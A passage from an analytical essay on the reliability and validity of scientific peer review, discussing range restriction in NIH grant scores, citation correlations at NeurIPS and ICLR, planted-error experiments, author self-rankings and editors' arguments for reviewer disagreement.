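Reviewers for the Foundation Dam disagreed least, but the foundation has the lowest ICC because of range restriction: its scores were bunched together, so even a small amount of noise made up most of their variation. The Kavli Trust has the most disagreement and the second-highest ICC. (Only twelve people reviewed for Kavli, so its figures may say more about them than about the trust's procedure.)

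Range restriction is at the centre of a dispute about grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process with real proposals in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement among reviewers, was zero, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.14. A later paper by other researchers cited this result to support the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

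But the NIH had funded all 25 proposals in the experiment, some of them after revision, so they came from roughly the top 18% of applications. UW–Madison, where the researchers worked, described the finding more carefully in its announcement, saying that reviewers' scores could not separate the remaining proposals once the weaker ones were gone.

In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) measured reviewer agreement in two complete sets of grant applications. One set had 2,076 applications to the NIH, scored from 1 to 9, mostly by three reviewers each. The other had 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), each with three scores from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.34 for a single reviewer in the NIH set and 0.37 in the AIBS set. For the average of three reviewers, it was 0.61 and 0.64,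 respectively.

They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the ICC for only the best ones. In both sets, the estimate was zero for any group smaller than about the top 70%. It was also zero for groups of the weakest applications, up to about the bottom 45%. An agency's reviewers can therefore distinguish fairly well between applications overall and still have an ICC of zero for the strong ones, so the result from Pier and colleagues does not show that NIH review is arbitrary.

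This demonstration exaggerates the effect, however, because Erosheva and colleagues chose the best applications using the same scores they then tested for agreement. An application reaches the top of a ranking partly on merit and partly because its three reviewers happened to be generous. Keeping only the applications with the highest average scores leaves averages that are closer together than the reviewers' noise alone would make them, so the formula returns zero even if the applications still differ in quality. With an ICC of 0.34 and scores that follow a bell curve, this would happen for any group smaller than about the top 55%.

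Pier and colleagues used new reviewers, so their ICC of zero needs a different calculation. If reviewers have an ICC of 0.34 across all applications and the NIH funds the top 18% by the average of three scores, new reviewers of the funded proposals should have an ICC of about 0.21, above the interval that Pier and colleagues found. If the NIH instead picked the best 18% without error, the funded proposals would be more alike and the ICC would be about 0.10, inside the interval. The actual selection was probably between these extremes, since panels discuss proposals and revision may also make them more similar. Range restriction therefore explains most of the fall from 0.34 and might explain all of it.

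In this calculation, the better an agency selects proposals, the lower the measured agreement between reviewers on the ones it funded. A low ICC for funded proposals therefore can't show that the agency selected badly.

Agreement on the best proposals can matter to applicants when an agency funds fewer than one in five applications, because its hardest decisions are then between nearly equal proposals. The figure of 0.61 for the whole pool doesn't show how well reviewers agree on those. Erosheva and colleagues think the whole-pool figure is the only meaningful one, because the NIH asks reviewers to score against all possible applications. They suggest that reviewers might make finer distinctions if asked to compare only the best proposals. Nobody has tested this on the NIH data, and an agency that has to choose among the best proposals needs to know how well its reviewers can tell them apart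 under the present procedure.

In the recreated panels, discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them, as it did at NeurIPS in 2021. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results as Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. Range restriction can't explain this difference, because all these figures come from the same pool of strong proposals.

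### Setting one figure beside another

Published ICCs for grant reviewing vary widely, even before any discussion. Most of the figures below come from a summary by Erosheva and colleagues. The NSF ratings come from the re-review study of 150 proposals.

| Funder | Proposals | Part of the pool | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150 | Funded and rejected | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 |
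| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | All | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | All with enough reviews | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| AIBS | 72 | All | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| NIH | 2,076 | All | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Recreated NIH panels | 25 | Funded only | 0 | 0 |

The Australian figures, from studies by Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, may be lower than the Austrian one because the Australian agency removed the 22% of proposals it judged weakest before sending the rest to reviewers. If those proposals really were the weakest, an ICC of 0.17 for the rest would correspond to about 0.27 for the whole pool, practically the same as in Austria. If the screening was less accurate, the correction would be smaller. Mutz and colleagues quote slightly higher Australian figures, 0.21 for the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 for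 the sciences. This tiny difference between fields is no better evidence of a real difference in reviewer agreement than the gap between countries.

The last column of the table also depends on how many reviewers each funder used. The NSF and Australian averages are based on about four reviewers per proposal, and the Austrian average on fewer than three.

Verbal labels don't help much either, because studies define them differently. Erosheva and colleagues call an ICC above 0.6 good, following a rule of thumb from Cicchetti. Hesselberg and colleagues follow a different guide that sets the threshold at 0.75, so the Norwegian Cancer Society's 0.65 falls short. They calculate that the four Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

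Some studies use a measure that makes such comparisons impossible. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, studied 24,897 proposals to a European fellowship and training programme. Three reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 100, and the median average deviation was 5.4 points, which Pina and colleagues call good agreement. It corresponds to noise of roughly eight points, less than in any of the Austrian fields. Whether this is good agreement depends on how far apart the proposals are. If their true differences are also about eight points, the ICC for one reviewer is about 0.5, but if they are four points, it is about 0.2.

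A difference in ICC between two fields is therefore weak evidence about their reviewers unless the reviewers in both fields used the same scale and judged complete pools of submissions. Comparing kappa also requires similar rejection rates. The Austrian data nearly meet the conditions for comparing ICC, but the fields still rank differently by noise in points than by ICC.

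## What can stand in for a paper's true quality

None of the agreement figures so far measures whether reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would accept the same papers, so their flip rate would be zero and their kappa would be 1, but the decisions would be worthless.

An auditor needs a reference standard to detect an error that all reviewers share, but a paper never gets an agreed correct score. Boudreau points out that even when a manuscript is finished, reviewers have to predict how important and general its results will be, and judge whether they are plausible without repeating the work. The editor's decision can't serve as the standard, because it depends on the same noisy reports. Researchers have instead tried later citations, errors planted in manuscripts, the average opinion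 of a large pool of reviewers, and authors' rankings of their own papers.

### Later citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up its submissions on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Because a few papers collect thousands of citations and most collect far fewer, they compared review scores with the logarithm of the citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 with a standard error of 0.049, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, most of which had come out in other venues, it was 0.22 with a standard error of 0.038. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the conference's reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

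Range restriction accounts for part of this contrast. Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens their correlation with citations. If scores and citations followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the lowest-scoring three quarters and about 0.15 among the top quarter. The measured 0.05 is roughly two standard errors below 0.15, so chance could just about explain the remaining difference.

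The contrast also hardly appears at ICLR. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports correlations with citations for a sample of ICLR papers and quotes earlier correlations from Tran and colleagues for ICLR 2020.

| Papers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 (including withdrawn papers) |
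| Sample of 126 ICLR papers | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The last row covers only 126 papers, so either figure in it could easily be off by 0.2. *ReviewGuard* (2026) found a correlation of 0.18 for 1,000 accepted papers, close to the ICLR 2020 figure. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a weak positive correlation among accepted papers at most venues but a negligible one at NeurIPS. The 2014 result may therefore reflect NeurIPS in particular more than reviewers in general.

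An auditor could avoid the restricted range by comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, but acceptance itself brings readers. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) measured how much the journal affects citations by finding papers that had each appeared in two different journals. The text was the same, so any consistent difference in citations had to come from the journal. The paper found that a journal's prestige brings its papers extra citations, which it calls a Matthew effect. If a famous conference accepted papers by lottery, the accepted papers would probably still get more citations than the rejected ones, so comparing citations would make random selection look like good judgement.

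The same effect may have inflated the 0.22 for rejected NeurIPS papers. The ones with better scores probably got into better venues later, which would have brought them more citations even if they weren't better papers. So studies of accepted papers tend to understate how well scores predict citations, and studies that include papers from many venues tend to overstate it.

Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. When *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* divided the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between scores and citations became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Results can also depend on which citation-based measure is used. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate how far each ICLR paper had changed the direction of later research. Among 8,586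 accepted papers, this measure had no correlation with review scores, and rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in its top tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). Reviewers may be unable to predict which papers will change later research, but a very noisy measure would give the same result.

### Citations from funded grants

Grant reviewers' scores can be tested in the same way. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, with 0 as the best, and mostly funds applications in that order. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. The analysis controlled for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the scores apparently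 contained information that a CV would not have shown.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, came to a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If we pick one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

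The two analyses are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, grants received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each percentile point worse they scored, and a trend that clear in so many grants can't be due to chance. But a typical grant's citation count was about 600 away from what its score predicted. An advantage of ten percentile points predicted about 96 more citations, which matters to an agency that funds thousands of grants but is little help in comparing any two of them.

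Fang and colleagues also say that scores can't distinguish between grants in the range from 3 to 20, but this claim is less well supported. Grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, while grants with neighbouring worse scores did not differ significantly. But with about 5,000 grants at each score, a real difference of ten citations between neighbours would be too small to detect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* repeats the claim and supports it with the 54% figure, which covers the whole range from 0 to 20.

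Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that no study of funded grants can fairly test the reviewers. (Both worked at the NIH centre that organises the reviews.) Their main reason is range restriction, which they illustrate with a test for selecting trainee pilots. The test scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

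Range restriction probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation between NIH scores and citations, though. The correlation was about 0.09 in the reanalysis. By the same bell-curve calculation as for NeurIPS, it would have been about 0.19 if the NIH had funded every application, which is still weak.

Lindner and Nakamura's other reasons are specific to grants. In 2007 and 2008, about 15% of new awards went to applications that would have missed out on score alone but that NIH staff judged to be better than their scores suggested. This weakens the link between scores and results. Staff also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, so the research that produced the citations differed somewhat from what the panel had scored. Fang and colleagues describe an effect in the opposite direction, in which applications funded despite poor scores often get their money later and with a reduced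 budget, so they may produce less for reasons unrelated to their quality. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a valid test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores.

Lindner and Nakamura also object to citations as a measure. Researchers tend to cite whatever supports their argument, so papers with striking results collect more citations than equally sound papers with weak or negative ones. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. Successful replication would be better evidence that a result is true, but as Lindner and Nakamura note, scientists rarely repeat each other's studies.

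### Planted errors

An auditor who puts an error into a manuscript knows for certain that it is there. Boudreau describes an experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal, in which Fiona Godlee and her colleagues took a recently accepted paper and, with its authors' consent, inserted eight errors, including inconsistent statistics and a misinterpretation of the findings. About 221 reviewers sent reports, in five groups that differed in whether reviewers saw the authors' names and had to sign. Reviewers in every group reported between 1.7 and 2.1 errors on average. Smith (1997), then the BMJ's editor, adds in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

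William Baxt and colleagues had tried something similar at Annals of Emergency Medicine, using an invented trial of a migraine treatment. Schroter, Black and colleagues later sent three test papers to 607 BMJ reviewers, some of whom received training after the first paper (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

| Paper | Errors planted | Average number reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
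| BMJ, accepted paper (Godlee) | 8 | 1.7–2.1 | 21–26% |
| Annals of Emergency Medicine, major errors | 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Annals of Emergency Medicine, minor errors | 13 | 3.3 | 25% |
| BMJ, first test paper, major errors | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| BMJ, second test paper, major errors | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| BMJ, third test paper, major errors | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The results are very similar for six sets of errors that different people devised. Training had only a slight effect. If each reviewer reports 30% of the errors, three independent reviewers will together report at most about two thirds. The figure is lower when some errors are easier to notice than others, because reviewers tend to report the same ones. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers reported one error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other in each of the three papers.

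Unlike an ordinary noise audit, these experiments can reveal a fault that nearly all reviewers overlook.

But the counts probably understate what reviewers noticed because, as Boudreau points out, the experimenters could count only the errors mentioned in the reports. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. This could also explain some of the missing errors in the migraine trial, where only 15 of 203 reviewers recommended acceptance. At that rate, the chance that at least two of three reviewers would recommend the paper is about 1.5%. So a journal can reject a paper even when its reviewers miss most of the errors.

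But among Schroter's reviewers, more than 60% of those who rejected a paper had reported the biased assignment, compared with less than 40% of those who did not. This suggests that finding the error led some reviewers to reject, though reviewers careful enough to find it might also have been stricter in general. An experimenter could measure the errors' effect on the decision by sending some reviewers a version without them. Boudreau suggests varying the number of errors in this way.

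An experimenter can also use a planted error to test for bias. In 1977 Michael Mahoney gave 67 reviewers different versions of one psychology paper, all containing the same contradiction. About 31% of reviewers noticed it when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, and 71% when the results went against it. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller. But because the contradiction was equally wrong in both versions, comparing how often reviewers noticed it is more informative than comparing average scores, which might differ because some reviewers had good reason to find one result more interesting.

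All of these experiments measure errors that reviewers missed. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* measured errors that reviewers wrongly claimed to have found. It used a language model to check concrete criticisms from NeurIPS 2021 reviews against the papers, and the papers clearly refuted 18% of these criticisms. Some of the refuted criticisms may have been fair when written, because the check used the final versions and authors could have fixed the problems after the review.

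Errors of this kind are a good test of whether reviewers check a paper carefully, but a paper without errors can still be trivial. Reviewers who find every mistake might be no better than others at recognising an important idea.

### The average of all eligible reviewers

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* avoids the search for an outside standard. Since nobody can observe a paper's true quality, even if it exists, the target becomes the average score that the paper would get from everyone qualified to review it:

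target for paper *i* = average of *Y*ᵢᵣ over all eligible reviewers *r*

where *Y*ᵢᵣ is the score that reviewer *r* would give the paper. A real committee is then a small sample from this population, and its error is the difference between its average and the population's.

This definition makes the reviewers' average the correct answer, so reviewers as a group can't be biased. The bias term in the error equation disappears, so an auditor could calculate a conference's accuracy from its noise alone.

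A drawback of this convenient definition is that if all eligible reviewers counted references, as in the example by Cortes and Lawrence, the number of references would be the paper's true quality and every committee would be perfectly accurate. True quality would also depend on the conditions of review. In the experiment with the finance paper, the correct score would have been much higher for reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name than for those who saw Sabiou Inoua's. It would change again if the conference broadened its criteria for eligible reviewers.

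The definition can even count an improvement as a fault. Suppose nearly all reviewers overlook a mistake in a proof, and the conference gives them a checklist that makes them look for it. Their scores fall. Because the target is the average score without the checklist, the fall counts as bias introduced by the checklist.

The target is also hard to measure. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* estimates that it could take dozens of independent reviewers per paper, and no existing set of reviews has that many. At NeurIPS 2014, one reviewer's noise was 1.23 points, so a conference would need about 24 reviewers per paper to bring the standard error of the average score down to a quarter of a point. WPOM came fairly close to that number with eighteen reviews, but only for one manuscript.

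The average rating from all eligible reviewers is the right standard, though, for judging an author's complaint of bad luck with reviewers. The author is claiming that most qualified people would have liked the paper better, and that average would prove or refute the claim.

### What the authors think

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer does, but they are not impartial. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021 shortly after the submission deadline and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years. The authors' median estimate of their own paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, nearly three times the eventual acceptance rate of 25.8%.

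An author who overrates all their papers equally can still rank them correctly, so Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. The correlation between the two 2021 committees was 0.586. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a second committee's average scores would have reversed the order of such a pair only about a fifth of the time. So committees seem to agree with each other more than with authors. The comparison is rough, because two papers by one author are probably more alike than two random submissions.

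Co-authors who had written the same two papers together disagreed in 32% of cases about which was better, when guessing would give 50%. Reviewers would disagree only slightly more often. After correction for each reviewer's severity, two reviewers' scores at the 2014 conference had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.50, which implies that they would order a random pair of papers differently 33% to 38% of the time.

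Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence against models of peer review that assume each paper has a true quality, because authors should be the most likely to know that quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who include some of the same people, write that measuring a paper's merits objectively may be impossible.

 

That may go too far. Two papers by the same team in the same year are often of similar quality, and people will disagree about near ties even if one paper is slightly better. Co-authors may also have done most of the work on different papers and favour their own. Authors returned only about 36% of the rankings requested in the survey, and those who answered may not be typical. Still, the survey shows that an auditor can't get a dependable standard by asking an author for a ranking, because the answer depends heavily on which author replies.

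Authors' rankings of their own papers carry some information, though. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared these rankings with later citations for submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference. The papers that authors ranked highly received significantly more citations than those they ranked low, even among papers with similar review scores. Grouping the papers by review score showed no significant difference in citations. Authors may recognise their best work, but they also decide which paper to present, promote and build on, and those choices bring citations to the paper they already preferred.

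### One quality or several

The choice of standard can decide the result of a study. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested five ways of having a language model assess papers and compared the assessments with three standards: reviewers' scores, citations and the conference's decisions. The five methods ranked in a different order on each standard, and none came first on all three.

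We would expect this if quality has several parts. Boudreau treats it as a bundle of attributes that can't be reduced to one number. The 2014 NeurIPS instructions listed four criteria: technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance. Reviewers discussed these in writing, then gave a single score from 1 to 10 for how strongly they would argue for or against acceptance. A 7 meant that the reviewer voted to accept but would not be upset by a rejection. The instructions did not specify weights for the four criteria.

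Cortes and Lawrence also compared citations to the accepted papers with reviewers' answers to two other questions. Answers on whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with its citations, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the main score. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use and cite. Alternatively, reviewers may feel most confident in popular fields, where papers also collect more citations. In either case, the same reviewers' other answers contained information related to later citations that the main score missed.

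*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* found that reviewers' ratings of separate aspects of a paper, apart from their confidence, all rose with the overall score. A single score is therefore a reasonable summary of papers that are good or bad in every respect, but it works much less well for papers that are strong in one respect and weak in another.

Suppose two reviewers agree that one paper deserves 9 for rigour and 4 for novelty, and that another deserves 4 for rigour and 9 for novelty. The first reviewer gives rigour 70% of the weight and novelty 30%, so the papers get 7.5 and 5.5. The second reviewer reverses the weights and gives them 5.5 and 7.5. An audit would record a two-point disagreement on each paper and count it as pattern noise, although the reviewers agree on how rigorous and novel each paper is. No later evidence about the papers could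 show which reviewer was right, because the correct score depends on how much the conference values rigour and novelty, and it has not told the reviewers.

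## How much reviewer disagreement is a fault

Anyone who calls disagreement between two reviewers noise assumes that they should agree, even when both judge sensibly and differ only in how much weight they give to rigour and novelty.

### The case for agreement

Bonavia and Marin-Garcia defend this assumption in their audit of WPOM. Following Kahneman and his co-authors, they separate judgement from taste. Two specialists may prefer different paintings, but the owner of a painting expects them to appraise it at similar prices. Bonavia and Marin-Garcia think reviewing is more like appraisal. They accept that a reviewer's values play some part, but they compare reviewing to sentencing in court, where two very different sentences for the same case would be unfair.

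They also argue that a journal picks reviewers more or less at random from a pool of people it considers equally qualified. Anyone in that pool could have received the manuscript, so the author's result should not depend on who did, whatever score the paper deserved.

The argument holds only if reviewers are interchangeable. They roughly are at a large conference such as NeurIPS, where nobody could say which of the two committees in 2014 was the right one for a given paper. They are much less so at a journal whose editor chose each reviewer for a different reason.

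### Editors who want disagreement

Several journal editors disputed the assumption that reviewers should agree in their 1991 comments on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*. John Bailar, who had edited the Journal of the National Cancer Institute in the 1970s, called reliability, fairness and objectivity "inappropriate goals" in his title. He argued that peer review exists to improve decisions about what to publish and fund, and that fairness to authors is at most a welcome by-product. For a trial of a new blood pressure drug, an editor might choose a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a statistician. They should notice different strengths and faults, so the editor has no reason to expect the same verdict from all three. If they agreed too much, Bailar would suspect that the editor had chosen badly and that one of them was redundant.

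On this view, reviewers supply information rather than votes. Bailar's review form asked for a recommendation, but he found the answers of little use, and it was not unusual for his journal to publish a paper that three reviewers had advised against. He regularly used reviewers who could never criticise a colleague directly and others who never found a paper good enough, because he knew how to interpret their comments.

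Charles Kiesler, a psychologist and editor, also lowered agreement on purpose. He might send a manuscript to a statistician and a Freudian theorist, or to a supporter and an opponent of its theory, to see the best and the worst that anyone could say about it. Then he reviewed it himself. Henry Roediger, another psychologist and editor, pointed out that an editor could easily raise agreement by sending each paper only to like-minded reviewers. He assumed nobody would seriously propose doing this.

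These editors make a convincing case that good decisions don't require reviewers to agree. They don't show that their own decisions were good, and Bailar suspected that nobody had found a way to measure this. Kiesler offered some evidence from the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, where both reviewers wanted to publish about 15% of the manuscripts and the journal had room for about 15%. He therefore called the reliability of the process very good. But two reviewers who each accepted 39% of manuscripts by drawing lots would also agree to accept about 15% of them (0.39 × 0.39 = 0.15). The match shows that reviewers agreed on enough papers to fill the journal, but those may not have been the right papers.

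If a good editor can turn conflicting reports into a wise decision, two good editors should usually reach the same decision even when their reviewers disagree. The NeurIPS experiments partly test this, because each copy of a paper had its own area chair. The final decisions still differed about two thirds as often as random ones would have, which is a serious problem for Bailar's defence, at least at conferences. But the two area chairs had also read different reports. A fairer test would give two journal editors the same reports and compare their decisions.

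### Sharing a criterion and applying it differently

Bailar's cardiologist and statistician look at different parts of a paper. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee argues that reviewers can also reasonably disagree about the same part.

She begins with reliability researchers' assumption that every submission has a single overall quality, which reviewers should detect as an intelligence test detects intelligence. By that standard, peer review does very poorly. Psychologists expect a reliability above 0.9 from an intelligence test and get about 0.6 from essay marking and 0.2 from Rorschach inkblots. A single reviewer's reliability is usually closest to the Rorschach figure.

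Lee's objection comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Two scientists may both want accurate theories and still disagree about which of two theories is more accurate, because they differ on which phenomena a theory most needs to explain. The definition of accuracy does not settle this. Lee says the same about the criteria on a review form. Editors in many fields agree that novelty matters, but medical researchers tend to look for a new treatment that beats the standard one, while social scientists prefer a new effect to a repeat of an old study. She expects similar differences between reviewers within a field.

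If Lee is right, reviewers should disagree about individual criteria as well as about the overall score, and they do. She cites figures for Australian grant proposals in which the reliability of a single reviewer's ratings was 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. But careless reviewing would produce equally low figures. Vague definitions should also cause more disagreement about originality or importance than about methods, yet in two of Lee's three sources, reviewers agreed slightly less about methods.

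Lee considers such disagreements reasonable during a scientific revolution, when each competing theory has its own successes and failures. For ordinary periods, she leaves the question open and asks researchers to find out how much of the variation in ratings comes from reasonable disagreement.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Cortes and Lawrence give another reason not to aim for agreement, which is that a committee will always make some mistakes and we may not want it to make the same ones every time. Suppose all reviewers share a prejudice against a certain kind of good paper, so every committee rejects it. An author who submits such a paper to three conferences will be rejected by all three. If a quarter of committees, by chance, appreciate such papers, the author has a 58% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.75³). Kiesler adds that a shared prejudice, such as a preference for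 well-known researchers or institutions, makes reviewers' ratings more similar.

A small survey by Armstrong and Hubbard suggests that requiring reviewers to agree would hurt papers whose data contradict the prevailing view. They asked 20 current or recent editors of American psychology journals about such papers, and 16 replied. Seven could not remember publishing one in the last two years of their tenure. The other nine each described the one they remembered best. Only one of the nine papers had unanimous support from reviewers, and its editor had invited it and picked sympathetic reviewers. Four had split the reviewers evenly. The sample is tiny and the answers depend on memory, but a journal that required consensus would have rejected most of these papers.

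None of this is a good reason not to reduce noise. Random mistakes are better than consistent ones only if they are no more frequent. Adding noise to a prejudiced committee's decisions gives unpopular papers a chance, but the committee will also reject some good papers that it used to accept. Random mistakes help an author only if the author can submit elsewhere. Lee observes that psychology has many leading journals, so an unlucky author can try again. Astrophysics has very few, and they limit the harm from random mistakes by accepting most submissions.

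### Arranging the differences on purpose

Lee concedes that even when every review is reasonable, another set of reasonable reviewers might have produced a different decision. The outcome then depends on whose perspectives the author happened to get, which for the author is just as arbitrary as an outcome caused by carelessness.

A journal can get different perspectives on a paper without leaving the mix to chance. Suppose half of its reviewers are statisticians, who would all give a certain paper 4 out of 10, and half are clinicians, who would all give it 8. The journal assigns two reviewers to each paper and accepts papers with an average score of at least 6.

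| Reviewers | Average score | Chance with two random reviewers | Chance with one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statisticians | 4 (reject) | 25% | 0% |
| One of each | 6 (accept) | 50% | 100% |
| Two clinicians | 8 (accept) | 25% | 0% |

The paper has a one in four chance of rejection if the editor picks reviewers at random. Picking one reviewer of each kind makes the decision the same every time and ensures that the editor hears both views.

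This example also helps with a dispute between Cicchetti and Kiesler. Kiesler said that choosing reviewers for their differences lowers the correlation between their ratings. Cicchetti replied that a balanced choice should, if anything, make reviews more reliable, since reviewers picked at random from all of psychology would agree even less. Both can be right, because two random reviewers in the example are four points apart half the time, while a pair with one of each kind is always four points apart. Choosing one of each therefore doubles the squared noise between reviewers from 4 to 8, but the average score no longer varies.

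An audit that compares individual reviewers would therefore show this journal becoming much noisier, even though its decisions had just stopped depending on luck. When an editor gives reviewers different roles, the auditor should compare statisticians with other statisticians, or choose a second set of reviewers in the same way and see whether the decision changes.

Cicchetti also objected strongly to Bailar's habit of keeping reviewers who approved or condemned everything, and would have removed them. Bailar knew these reviewers and could make allowances for them, but authors who submitted papers to him had to trust that he did so correctly. An area chair at a conference with thousands of reviewers usually doesn't know them well enough to make such allowances.

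### What the NeurIPS reviewers wrote

Different scores may mean that reviewers contradict each other or only that they noticed different things. To find out which, someone has to read the reviews. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 2,319 reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each reviewed by two committees. The model split each review into single points, such as a missing comparison or an unclear definition, and matched points about the same issue.

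A paper's reviewers, typically seven or eight people, raised 27 different issues between them. For 81% of the issues, only one reviewer mentioned it. To estimate how many issues further reviewers would have raised, Liu and colleagues treated issues like animal species and reviewers like field trips. If most species turn up on only one trip, there must be many that nobody has seen yet. The formula is

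total issues = issues seen + ((*m* − 1) ÷ *m*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ (2(*f*₂ + 1))

where *m* is the number of reviewers, *f*₁ the number of issues that exactly one reviewer raised, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two raised. Take an invented paper with eight reviewers and 27 issues, of which 22 came from one reviewer, three from two reviewers and two from more. The formula gives about 78 issues in total. Liu and colleagues' estimate for a typical paper is about 90. One reviewer raises about five, and on average this comes to 6.4% of all the issues that the pool would eventually raise.

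Small errors in matching issues can change this percentage a lot. Suppose that in the invented paper, the language model had counted two issues, each raised by two reviewers, as four of the 22 single-reviewer issues. After correction, *f*₁ is 18 and *f*₂ is 5, and the estimated total drops from 78 to 47. One reviewer would then cover about 11% of the total instead of 6%. The issues also include praise and small requests, so the percentage is not the share of a paper's serious faults that a reviewer finds.

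The overlap between the committees does not depend on the formula. Only 34% of reviewers' points had a match in the other committee's reviews, even when the model counted a general and a more specific version of a point as the same. Exact restatements made up 12%. Opinions, such as the view that a technique looked incremental, recurred more often (40%) than points a reader could check in the paper (31%). At WPOM, reviewers had agreed most about checkable points, but they had all been given a checklist of where to look.

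Lee cites a much older study that found a similar result without using a language model. Fiske and Fogg analysed more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to psychology journals and found that two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticism, but also rarely contradicted each other.

So most of the difference between reviews consists of points that one reviewer made and another did not. Whether these extra points are useful depends on whether they are true. For 101 of the NeurIPS papers, the language model compared 5,527 checkable points with the text. It upheld 34%, meaning that the reviewer had said something was missing and a search did not find it. It refuted 18%, and had to quote a passage from the paper for each. It could not clearly settle the rest.

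These rates were about the same whether or not the other committee had raised the point. So among the checkable points that only one committee raised, roughly a third look like complementary knowledge, because they gave the area chair true information that the other committee had left out. Fewer than a fifth look like errors, and the remaining half could be either.

The share of complementary knowledge is probably too low, because the model could uphold only claims that something was missing. A reviewer's correct objection to a false step in a proof didn't count. The share of errors could be too low or too high. The model refuted a point only when it had a quotation, so it may have missed some errors. But 89% of the refuted points were claims that something was missing, and authors may have added it to the final versions that the model read. In a test with known answers, the model got 48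 of 50 right, but all 50 were simple claims that a paper had left something out. The sample contains only accepted papers, and reviewers might overlap more on papers with obvious flaws.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that a criticism was no more likely to be correct when both committees raised it, because the model refuted such criticisms as often as those that only one committee had raised. This may be an artefact of checking the criticisms against the papers' final versions. Authors are most likely to add what both committees asked for, so a fair criticism that both made is especially likely to look false when checked against the final version.

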